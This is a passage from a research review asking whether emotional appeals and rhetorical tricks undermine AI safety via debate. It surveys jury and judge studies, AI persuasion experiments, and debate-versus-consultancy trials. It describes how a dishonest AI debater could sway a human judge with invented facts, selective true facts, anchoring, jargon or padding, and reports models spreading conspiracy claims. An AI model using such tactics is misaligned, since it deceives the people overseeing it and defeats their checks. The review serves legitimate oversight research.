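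The most worrying result for debate comes from Salerno's 2017 research, in which some participants read a strong defence and others a weak one. The strong defence led to noticeably fewer guilty verdicts among participants who had only read about the victim's injuries, but it made much less difference among those who had also seen gruesome photographs. Debate relies on the judge responding to a good reply, and the emotional material seems to have made people respond less. But this is one experiment, and it used photographs rather than emotional writing.

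### Professional judges

Trial judges promise to put their feelings aside, and they have a lot of practice doing so. In six experiments, Wistrich and colleagues tested about 1,800 judges from the United States and Canada, most of them trial judges. Each judge read a one-page case about either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic person.

In one experiment, judges decided whether a Peruvian man who had pasted a forged visa into his genuine passport had forged an identification document. Some judges read that he was a father who wanted to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant. Others read that a drug cartel had hired him to track down a thief. His reason for coming is irrelevant to the legal definition of forgery, but 56% of the first group ruled for him, compared with 40% of the second.

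The other experiments followed the same plan. The last column gives the effect of the sympathetic version in log-odds, calculated from the judges' rulings.

| Case | Sympathetic person | Unsympathetic person | Ruled for the sympathetic person | Ruled for the unsympathetic person | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged visa | Father of a sick child | Man working for a drug cartel | 56% | 40% | 0.7 |
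| Medical marijuana | Accountant dying of cancer | Unemployed man on probation for assault | 84% | 54% | 1.5 |
| Strip search, suing alone | Student arrested at a protest | Armed robber | 84% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Strip search, suing for a group | The same student | The same robber | 65% | 51% | 0.6 |
| Credit card debt | Debtor who cared for a sick mother | Debtor who went on a beach holiday | 52% | 32% | 0.9 |
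| Search of a locker | Worker with marijuana | Worker with heroin | 56% | 45% | 0.4 |

A sixth experiment tested judges' loyalty to their own state more than their pity. The typical punitive damages award was $1 million against a polluter who lived in the judge's state and $1.5 million against one who lived elsewhere.

The strip search case suggests a way to weaken an appeal. The judges had to decide whether a city could search everyone who entered its jail, so their answer should not have depended on who was suing. When the student sued only for herself, she did much better than the robber. When she sued on behalf of everyone the jail had searched, her advantage shrank, though a reduction this large could fairly easily be chance (p = 0.07). Wistrich and colleagues think the group lawsuit reminded the judges of the other prisoners, most of whom were less like her. An opponent in an AI debate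 could try the same thing by describing the people a moving story leaves out.

Some groups of judges did not favour the sympathetic person. Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials treated the dying accountant and the man on probation almost identically. In an earlier version of the strip search case, 60 appellate judges in Ohio slightly favoured an armed robber over a nun, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even in the forged visa case, most judges would probably have ruled the same way for either man.

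Wistrich and colleagues chose hard legal questions and people who were extremely easy to like or dislike, and they expect feelings to matter less when the law is clear. In some cases the person's character was arguably relevant. For example, the researchers concede that someone who borrowed money to care for a sick mother may have been more likely to intend to repay it. They did not measure what the judges felt. In *Why Choose?*, Maroney argues that the experiments show the influence of general liking and disliking but reveal less about judges' emotions more broadly.

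None of the experiments asked the judges to decide what had happened, which is the kind of question most AI debate experiments use. Wistrich and colleagues believe emotion would affect findings of fact even more, because facts are often more uncertain than law, but they did not test this.

### Real trials

Researchers cannot randomly assign photographs in real trials, but they can compare verdicts with the strength of the evidence. In *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel compared real juries' verdicts with those the trial judges would have given. According to Wistrich and colleagues, Kalven and Zeisel attributed about 20% of the disagreements in criminal cases to the jury's sympathies. Even if judge and jury disagreed in a quarter of all trials, sympathy would explain a different verdict in only about one trial in twenty. This estimate would miss any case in which the same feeling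 swayed both judge and jury.

Kalven and Zeisel proposed the liberation hypothesis, which holds that jurors feel free to follow their sentiments when the evidence is close but follow the evidence when it is clear. *The Impacts of Evidence and Extralegal Factors in Jurors' Decisions*, published in 1986, tested this with 38 sexual assault trials in Indianapolis. Legally irrelevant factors influenced the jurors mostly in cases where the prosecution had little hard evidence. This pattern can appear even if jurors don't set their feelings aside in clear cases, because the same appeal changes fewer outcomes when the evidence is lopsided, as in the illustrative model.

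The judge in an AI debate may see a question as evenly balanced even if an expert would find it easy, and trained debaters could steer the exchange towards such questions. Strong evidence may therefore protect against emotional appeals less well in debate than in ordinary trials.

Unlike in the experiments with gruesome photographs, feelings in real trials do not always work against the defendant. Farrell and Givelber (2010), in *Liberation Reconsidered*, note that when judge and jury disagree, the jury is overwhelmingly the more lenient. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, likewise found that trial judges convicted more often than juries when the evidence was of middling strength. Sympathy for defendants may be part of the reason, but juries may also demand more proof than judges do.

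### More convictions do not always mean more errors

When a photograph raises the conviction rate, the extra convictions are mistakes only if the defendant is innocent, and most mock trials have no correct answer. Real trials rarely provide one either. If judge and jury disagree about whether the defendant committed the crime, one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Farrell and Givelber point out that Kalven and Zeisel never explicitly said the judge was right.

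Suppose, again only for illustration, that jurors convict 75% of guilty defendants and 25% of innocent ones, and so get 25 of every 100 verdicts wrong. Now suppose that every prosecutor shows gruesome photographs that raise the log-odds of conviction by 1.2, about the size of the shift in the 2004 experiment. Jurors would then convict 91% of the guilty and 52% of the innocent.

| Guilty defendants per 100 | Wrong verdicts without photographs | Wrong verdicts with photographs | Innocent people convicted without photographs | Innocent people convicted with photographs |
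|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 31 | 12–13 | 26 |
| 80 | 25 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

If half the defendants are guilty, the photographs lead to more wrong verdicts. If 80% are guilty, the photographs lead to fewer wrong verdicts, although they double the number of innocent people who go to prison. Similarly, whether an emotional appeal makes a debate judge less accurate depends on how often the side making it is wrong.

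Even when nobody knows the right verdict, an experiment can show that an appeal is misleading. The photograph of the severed leg contained no information about whether the manufacturer had cut corners, so any effect it had on people's answers to that question was unwarranted. Likewise, the father's sick daughter had no bearing on the legal meaning of forgery. In both cases, though, the irrelevant material could have pushed some people towards the correct answer.

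## Do emotional messages persuade better than accurate information?

An AI debater, unlike a trial lawyer, writes its whole case itself, usually within a word limit. It can state the same facts in more emotional language, or leave out some of them to make room for a moving story.

The rewriting test described earlier measures the effect of wording. To study which content persuades best, researchers have some persuaders rely on facts and others on stories or feelings, then compare how much each group changes people's opinions. The two methods can give different results, because emotional wording might make an argument slightly more convincing but help less than another fact would have in the same space.

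### The same argument with more or less emotion

Chen and Eger used the rewriting test on 250 pairs of arguments, 50 from each of five English and German collections. Each pair contained an emotional argument and a calm one for the same position. GPT-4o made three altered versions of each pair by toning down the emotional argument, adding emotion to the calm one, or doing both. Five people said which argument was more convincing in the original pair and in each altered version.

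Suppose a reader compares a moving speech about refugees with a dry one, then compares them again after GPT-4o has toned down the moving one. Chen and Eger count emotion as helping if she finds the moving speech more convincing at first but changes her mind after the edit. They count it as hurting if she first prefers the dry speech and then switches to the toned-down one.

Depending on the collection, roughly 54% to 62% of judgements stayed the same. In speeches from the British and German parliaments, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points on average. In arguments from an online portal, it helped and hurt about equally often, in roughly 18% of cases each. In a set of German arguments about health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger think the topics in this set often required more factual evidence.

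They conclude that emotion, when it matters, more often makes an argument convincing than unconvincing. The margin is small. Three of the five collections came from parliaments, so the average advantage over all five is roughly:

(3 × 8 + 0 − 16) / 5 ≈ 2 percentage points

Many of the changed judgements may also be noise. All five readers agreed in at most 16% of comparisons, so a nearly indifferent reader could easily have answered differently the second time. Random changes should help emotional arguments about as often as they hurt them, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. Even in parliamentary speeches, a gap of 8 points would raise an even chance of winning to about 58%, a shift of about 0.3 in log-odds. The shift is 1.5 for the appeal in the illustrative model and about 1.2 for the torture story in the 2004 mock trial.

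The questions in most AI debate experiments have factual answers, so they are probably closer to the German set than to parliamentary speeches. If so, emotional language could lose a debater votes. But no reader in this experiment had to choose between a true answer and a false one, because both arguments always supported the same position. Chen and Eger also treated emotion as a single quantity, without separating fear from joy or justified feelings from unjustified ones.

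### Can emotion hide a bad argument?

Emotional language could help the dishonest side by keeping the judge from noticing a flaw, even if it doesn't make that side's case more attractive. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner et al., 2025) tested this with 200 short fallacious arguments, 40 for each of five fallacies. The fallacies included circular claims, which assume what they set out to prove, and false causality, which treats one event as the cause of another without good reason.

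Four AI models wrote a total of 800 emotional versions of these arguments by adding a personal story, adding an imagined scene or swapping neutral words for loaded ones. In one example, people who "don't like" K-pop became people who "hate" it. Three people read each argument, named any fallacy they saw, reported the emotion they felt most strongly and rated how convincing the argument was.

The researchers scored the readers' detection of fallacies with F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It combines precision, the share of a reader's accusations that are correct, with recall, the share of the real cases that the reader finds:

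F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaged over the types of fallacy, F1 was 0.563 for the original arguments and about 0.48 for the emotional versions, a relative fall of 14.5%. This is roughly the difference between a reader who finds five of ten circular arguments and one who finds four, if each also wrongly flags three others. The first reader has a precision of 5/8 and a recall of 5/10, which gives an F1 of 0.56. The second scores 0.47.

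A reader who mistakes a circular claim for a false cause is scored as wrong but still knows that the argument is flawed, so it would be a mistake to conclude that emotion made readers accept 14.5% more bad arguments. About 87% of all the readers' labels named some fallacy, and readers gave the lowest possible rating for convincingness 59% of the time. The emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing, which is close to nothing. Loaded words hid fallacies most effectively with three of the four models, yet arguments with loaded words were slightly less convincing than the originals.

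Part of the fall in F1 may come from rewrites that changed the fallacy. The answer key would be wrong for those arguments, so F1 would fall even if people reasoned as well as before. In a preliminary test of eight models, 89% of the rewrites kept the original fallacy. Chen and colleagues then selected models and techniques that preserved it well, but some of the 800 rewrites may still have changed it.

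The readers' performance was more strongly related to their own feelings. Those who felt fear had an F1 of 0.28 and those who felt sad 0.34, compared with 0.44 for those who felt nothing and 0.53 for those who felt enjoyment. Readers rated arguments as more convincing when they felt fear, sadness or enjoyment, and less convincing when they felt anger or disgust. In the jury research, by contrast, disgust sometimes helped the side that aroused it. This may be because jurors were disgusted by a crime or an injury, whereas these readers may have been disgusted by the argument.

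The experiment randomly assigned the wording of the messages, but not the emotions readers felt. Readers reported no emotion in almost half of their answers, and the intended emotion was often not the one they recognised in the text. Some readers may have felt afraid because they already believed an alarming argument. The results therefore do not show whether a debater who frightened a judge would make the judge worse at spotting errors.

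### Fear, vivid detail and single victims

Psychologists have studied emotional persuasion for decades, mostly in health campaigns and charity appeals. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined experiments on fear appeals, such as warnings about smoking, and found that the appeals had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A frightening warning usually contains information about how bad the danger is, so some of that effect may be a reasonable response to evidence.

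The evidence that vivid detail persuades is weaker. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found little support for the popular belief that vivid information sways judgement more than dull information does. Comparisons of anecdotes with statistics have given mixed results, perhaps because the effect depends on how emotionally involved people are. In a 2020 meta-analysis by Freling and colleagues, statistics tended to persuade better when people were not emotionally involved, and anecdotes tended to do better when the subject was a severe threat, a health problem or something that affected the person directly. If so, an anecdote would be more dangerous in a debate about a heart drug than in one about contract law.

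The best-known example of a story persuading better than statistics is the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one named person than to a large group. In a 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave about twice as much after reading about a seven-year-old girl in Mali as after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. Lee and Feeley later combined the available experiments and found a very small average effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the 2007 experiment with about a thousand people and found no effect.

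This evidence gives little reason to expect an emotional anecdote to reliably beat a good argument. But the effect could still be strong for particular topics, and a debater trained on thousands of verdicts could learn which ones.

### What works best for an AI persuader

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) classified replies in online arguments by whether they used logic, emotion or the writer's credibility to challenge someone's opinion. Replies that used only emotion succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 57% for replies that combined all three. The writers chose their own techniques, and skilled arguers may use more of them, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of emotion.

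Experiments with AI avoid this problem, because researchers can assign a strategy to the model at random. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

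The researchers gave the models eight kinds of instruction. One told the model to present a lot of facts and evidence. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, point out that other people agreed, imitate the rhetoric of parliamentary debates, or listen to the person's views before arguing. A combined instruction let the model choose among these techniques, and a basic one told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

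The instruction to use information worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with a control group. The next-best instruction moved them about 0.9 points less, and the basic instruction moved them by 8.3 points. Appeals to moral values and the listening technique did worse than the basic instruction.

None of the eight instructions was purely emotional, although storytelling came close. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested a purely emotional instruction, which told the model to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid imagery and talk of injustice. The experiment had 9,950 participants and compared this strategy with seven others, including presenting facts about the issue. The researchers measured whether people came to support a petition and whether they signed it with their real name and email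 address.

Presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for increasing support for the petition but the worst for getting people to sign it, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. The emotional strategy raised signing by at most about 4 points more than facts did, and a strategy that could use any technique raised it by 23.7 points. There was no sign that strategies that changed more minds also produced more signatures.

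A debate verdict is probably closer to an opinion than to a signature, because the judge only has to decide which answer is right, and acting on that decision takes no extra effort. The conversations also increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, so they seem to have worked partly by getting people to act on an opinion they already held. Emotion may matter more when a judge has to recommend an action, such as withdrawing a drug, than when the judge has to decide what the drug does.

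### Removing the facts

Research on conspiracy theories gives more direct evidence of what a persuader loses without facts. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI greatly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories they had described themselves. Critics could suspect that most of this effect came from the AI's polite manner or apparent neutrality. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) removed the possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans.

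In the first experiment, the ordinary version of the AI reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. A version that tried to inform people without trying to persuade them reduced it by 11.6 points. Presenting the conversation as a debate made no clear difference. But a version told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument reduced belief by only 3.8 points. Its actual effect may be even smaller, because in the second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

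The fact-free AI used far more stories, metaphors and examples in place of evidence. It also more often asked people to think about how their belief might harm others. It still had only about a third of the usual effect. This was a slightly unfair test of emotional appeals, because the researchers told the AI to avoid evidence but did not ask it to be as moving as possible. A model trained to arouse feeling might do better.

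Experienced human persuaders also gained no advantage from stories in another set of experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones where they relied on facts, and the AI beat them by 6 points.

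In the same research, fundraisers and an AI each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The AI increased donations by about 21p per person, while the fundraisers increased them by about 7p. However, people said the AI affected their emotions more than the fundraisers did. A fact about what a pound can do for a sick child may be moving in itself, so a debater does not always have to choose between information and emotion.

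### Why more claims persuade

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the number of claims strongly affects persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when the researchers told it to use information, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so 15 extra claims would correspond to about 4.5 points.

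The contest with human experts showed the same pattern. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while champion debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The debaters lost even when they had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it made an average of 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and only tied with debaters who had been coached further.

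*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier studies and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people, although results varied widely between studies. Newer models and longer conversations may partly explain why later research found AI more persuasive. A long conversation gives an AI more room for facts than a single message does.

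No experiment has changed the number of claims while holding everything else constant. An instruction to use information may also change how relevant or specific the claims are. In *Just the Facts*, a version of the AI that wrote half as much made about 18 claims instead of 26 and reduced belief by 13.8 points, at least as much as the longer version. The experiment was too small to rule out that the shorter version was moderately less persuasive, but it suggests that a few claims that answer a person's actual reasons can work as well as many.

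### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the changes that made a model more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. They had an AI with web access check 466,769 claims from the study's conversations, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than inaccurate. The finding suggests that a debater trying to win has less reason to tell the truth than it would if true facts persuaded best.

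| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use information | +2.3 on average, compared with the basic instruction | Down from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | +3.5 | Down 12.5 percentage points |
| Picking the reply that another model predicts will persuade best | +2.3 for open models | Down 2.2 percentage points |
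| Training on conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3, not statistically significant | Up 4.9 percentage points |
| Telling a model to make up information | −0.7, not statistically significant | Down 2.5 percentage points |

Training the models on successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because accuracy fell only slightly. After accounting for the total number of claims, there was no sign that false claims persuaded better than true ones. The errors were probably a side effect of making more claims, since a model that needs twenty-five supporting facts may run out of accurate ones.

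That is only partly reassuring, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion in the 2026 contest. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong (r = 0.05). They also felt they had learned about as much from false claims as from true ones.

The effects faded with time. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would help little in a debate, because the judge gives a verdict straight away.

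### Arguing for something false

Most political issues have no agreed correct answer, so the experiments on political persuasion cannot show how often an AI led people to the wrong one. Conspiracy theories allow a better test. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory. In the three experiments that used GPT-4o, a fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false.

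In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version gave similar results. People rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than those against it. However, large changes of mind were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the conspiracy when the AI argued against it, while 7% moved that far towards it when the AI argued in favour.

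When the AI was told to use only accurate arguments, it was much less successful at promoting conspiracy theories, raising belief by 4.6 points, while its ability to lower belief hardly changed. Some of the difference arose because the model argued against the theory when it could not find good evidence for it. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only about two thirds that of the standard version. The freedom to invent evidence therefore seems to help the false side much more than the true side.

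An AI could still mislead people with true statements. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard version arguing for a conspiracy raised belief by 11.5 points. It could do this, for example, by emphasising suspicious facts and leaving out the context that explained them. A fact-checker would find no false statements in such a case, even though the conclusion was wrong.

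### Is false information a greater danger than emotion?

These experiments suggest that a debater free to invent facts can persuade more effectively than one that only makes its language more emotional. Models that used information were consistently more persuasive than models that told stories or appealed to values. Adding emotion to a fixed argument had a small and sometimes negative effect. People also struggled to tell true claims from false ones, so judges who cannot check a hidden source text may have the same trouble.

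But in almost all of these experiments, there was no second AI to correct the first one's mistakes. The participants could object, but they usually knew much less than the AI. The experiments are therefore closer to consultancy than to debate, and they provide little evidence about whether an opponent can cancel the effect of an emotional appeal.

The conspiracy experiments ended with the closest thing to an opponent's reply. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. A good reply can therefore remove the effect of false information, at least when people hear it immediately.

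A real debate would be harder for the honest side. The correction came with the researchers' authority, and the AI that had promoted the conspiracy could not reply. In a debate, the judge does not know which side is lying, and a dishonest debater can dispute every correction. It can also make false claims faster than its opponent can refute them. If it takes 10 words to make a false claim and 30 to refute it, a debater with 300 words can make 30 claims, but an opponent with the same limit can refute only 10. This would matter less under the original debate proposal's rule that exposing one flaw is enough to win, because every false claim would give the opponent another flaw to expose.

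An emotional appeal may persuade less at first than a false factual claim but be harder to rebut. An opponent can check a false statistic against a source, but a description of grieving daughters may be true, so the opponent has to explain why it should count for little. In Salerno's 2017 experiment, a strong defence persuaded mock jurors less after they had seen gruesome photographs. None of the AI persuasion experiments tested whether a reply works less well against an emotional message than against a false factual one, so emotional appeals could be the greater danger in a debate.

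Emotion and accurate information can also work together to mislead a judge. A true story about an unusual death misleads in the same way as a true but suspicious-looking fact about an alleged conspiracy, because both leave out how common or relevant the event is. An opponent answering the story has to supply the missing context and also deal with the judge's grief.

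## How do human judges fare in AI debates?

Since 2022, researchers have tested whether adding an opponent helps human judges find the right answer. Early results were discouraging, but later experiments found that judges were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. An experiment from October 2026 found that debaters can still win votes with misleading styles of argument.

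### From no gain to ten points

Much of this research uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories. Most people who have only skimmed the story get the hardest questions wrong, but careful readers agree on the answer. In a debate, the judge chooses between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges one written argument for each answer and found no improvement. Debate might still help if each side can respond to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by much the same team, added a rebuttal to each argument, written by hired professional writers. Judges also saw excerpts, could consult the story itself, and had five minutes for each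 decision. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with both arguments and rebuttals, differences small enough to be chance.

Two people rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals and gave higher marks to those for the correct answer. Perhaps the judges gained nothing from the arguments because they could already check the story, and time spent on the arguments left less time for reading it. Judges with little incentive to admit doubt were also confidently wrong more often after reading the arguments.

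In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw only the parts of the story that debaters revealed, up to 250 characters per debater per turn. The debaters were people, many from New York University's debate team. Judges could question them and decided when to stop. They chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, even though the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

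These judges had good reason to be careful. After each session they received a score based on p, the probability they had given to the correct answer, and t, the number of times they had asked for another round:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

After one extra round, a judge who assigned a 90% probability to the correct answer scored about −0.2, while one who assigned it 10% scored about −3.4. A judge who was too easily swayed by one side would therefore fall quickly down the leaderboard.

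Most of the remaining mistakes were fixable. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate before anyone could respond to the reasoning behind the verdict. In consultancy, 52% of the errors occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Greater skill should therefore make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy, possibly because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

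Stronger models soon changed that result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Each debater had 150 words per turn, and software marked which of its quotations really came from the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues trained these judges and kept those who agreed most with one another and explained their verdicts well, so a casual judge might do worse.

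### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

If debaters could win by manipulating the judge, the judge's accuracy might fall as debaters became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament of 20 debaters built from four language models. Some picked the best of many candidate arguments, and some revised their arguments after criticism. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates without seeing the stories.

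The researchers gave the debaters Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. A debater with rating E₁ who meets an opponent with rating E₂ has a predicted chance of winning of

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A lead of 100 rating points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 200 points to 76%. Each debater received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. Debaters did better when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters, so the judge was more accurate when a more persuasive model debated a copy of itself. Human judges showed the same trend.

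This is the best evidence so far against the failure mode. If persuasiveness came mostly from tricks that suit any answer, improving both debaters would have left accuracy unchanged. If the tricks suited false answers better, accuracy would have fallen instead of rising. Accuracy did fall in consultancy, where there is no opponent, because more persuasive consultants gained more when they argued for the wrong answer. Having an opponent seems to be why persuasive skill improved accuracy in debate.

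Choosing the best of 16 arguments optimizes only weakly for persuasiveness, though. It can find only tactics that the model already uses fairly often, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rare tactic common. An AI also chose the arguments by guessing what would be persuasive, and it might not choose the one that would frighten a person most. Few people would feel much fear or anger over the plot of an unfamiliar science fiction story.

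### Judges who already have strong beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject that judges were more likely to care about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Participants judged each claim before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, which was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

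| Judges | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate, so the gap between debate and consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and only 4.7 points for sceptical judges. The 4.7-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.2). The larger gap for mainstream judges doesn't show that debate works better for people with mainstream beliefs, because it comes from the different effects of consultancy.

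Mainstream judges who began with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when a consultant argued against it, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Mainstream judges did much better when an opponent argued the other side, switching from right to wrong in only 9% of debates, compared with about 23% of all consultancies.

Debate was less impressive at correcting firm mistakes. Among judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, 33.3% switched to the right one after a debate, compared with 41.9% after consultancy. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that debate is especially good at changing the minds of confident judges who are wrong. Judges who are emotionally attached to an answer may be similarly hard to persuade.

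The published version of the study also covers claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues report that debate had an advantage of 4 to 10 points over consultancy across the two subjects. The COVID-19 result is at the top of that range, so debate apparently helped less with climate claims.

Rahman and colleagues measured beliefs and confidence but not emotions. Opinions about the pandemic are often emotional, but the debaters were supposed to argue from evidence and cite their sources, so any fear or anger probably came from the judges. A debater who deliberately encouraged a sceptic's distrust of doctors might have produced a different result.

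A judge may also have strong beliefs about the AI. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, which was not a debate, participants knew that GPT-4's answers were usually right. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question. Their final accuracy was 73% with GPT-4's research guidance and 74% without it, while accepting every answer would have given them 75%. Some participants said they became more confident in the AI because they found nothing to contradict it. In a debate, an opponent has an incentive to present contradicting evidence.

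Recchia and colleagues also ran a smaller preliminary experiment in which participants talked to GPT-3.5 before answering. Those who also read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not and 75% for the model alone. These results make the ten-point gains look less impressive, because a real AI adviser may be right much more often than an experimental consultant. Debate would then have to make judges more accurate than they would be if they simply agreed with the adviser.

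### Rhetorical tricks in detective stories

Unlike the experiments above, the one in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, gave one side a misleading style of argument to see whether that side would win more often.

In each debate, two AIs argued about who the culprit was in a short detective story. The honest debater accused the real culprit, and the dishonest one accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers had found that person especially suspicious. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The honest debater accused Fiona, whose pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, and the dishonest one accused a colonel with large pockets.

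Both debaters could use the whole story and had instructions not to invent facts. Each gave an opening account of events, then an argument, then a rebuttal. The researchers wrote a plain version of the debate for each of four stories. They then made versions in which one side used one of four manipulations, with two variants for each side:

4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates

None of the four manipulations was an emotional appeal. They exploited other weaknesses in human judgment:

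| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Organised its later arguments around facts from its opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Relied on a faulty inference, such as pretending that only two explanations were possible | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used legal, forensic or technical language that added nothing | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
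| Length | Used many more words than it needed and added a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

In the final sample, 369 people each judged one debate. They earned a small bonus if they named the culprit. Across all four manipulations, verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. No manipulation had a statistically significant effect on its own, but only about 75 people judged each one. There was no evidence that some manipulations worked better than others.

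The overall estimate comes from a model in which a manipulation adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that the side using it wins. That amount was 0.37, about a quarter of the size of the appeal in the illustrative model above and slightly more than the effect of emotional wording in the parliamentary speeches Chen and Eger studied.

In the raw results, 70.8% of judges in the plain debates chose the side that spoke first. That share was 66.9% when the first side used a manipulation and 49.7% when the second side did. The manipulations seem to have helped only the side that spoke second. But only 72 people judged the plain debates, so this pattern may be due to chance.

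Liu and colleagues also selected manipulations that were likely to work. Six AI models judged each debate with and without the manipulation. The researchers kept the manipulated version only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it, and otherwise generated a new one. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already swayed an AI, and ordinary jargon or padding would probably have less effect. But training a debater selects in a similar way, because the reward favours whatever has already persuaded a judge.

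Unlike most debaters, the opponents in these debates also never saw the manipulated wording. To keep the comparison clean, the researchers changed only the manipulated side's argument and rebuttal and left the other side's words as they were. The opponent answered the planned claims but could not complain that an argument was padded or that a choice between two explanations was false. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that rhetoric can sway a judge who hears both sides, but little evidence about whether an opponent who notices the trick can counter its effect.

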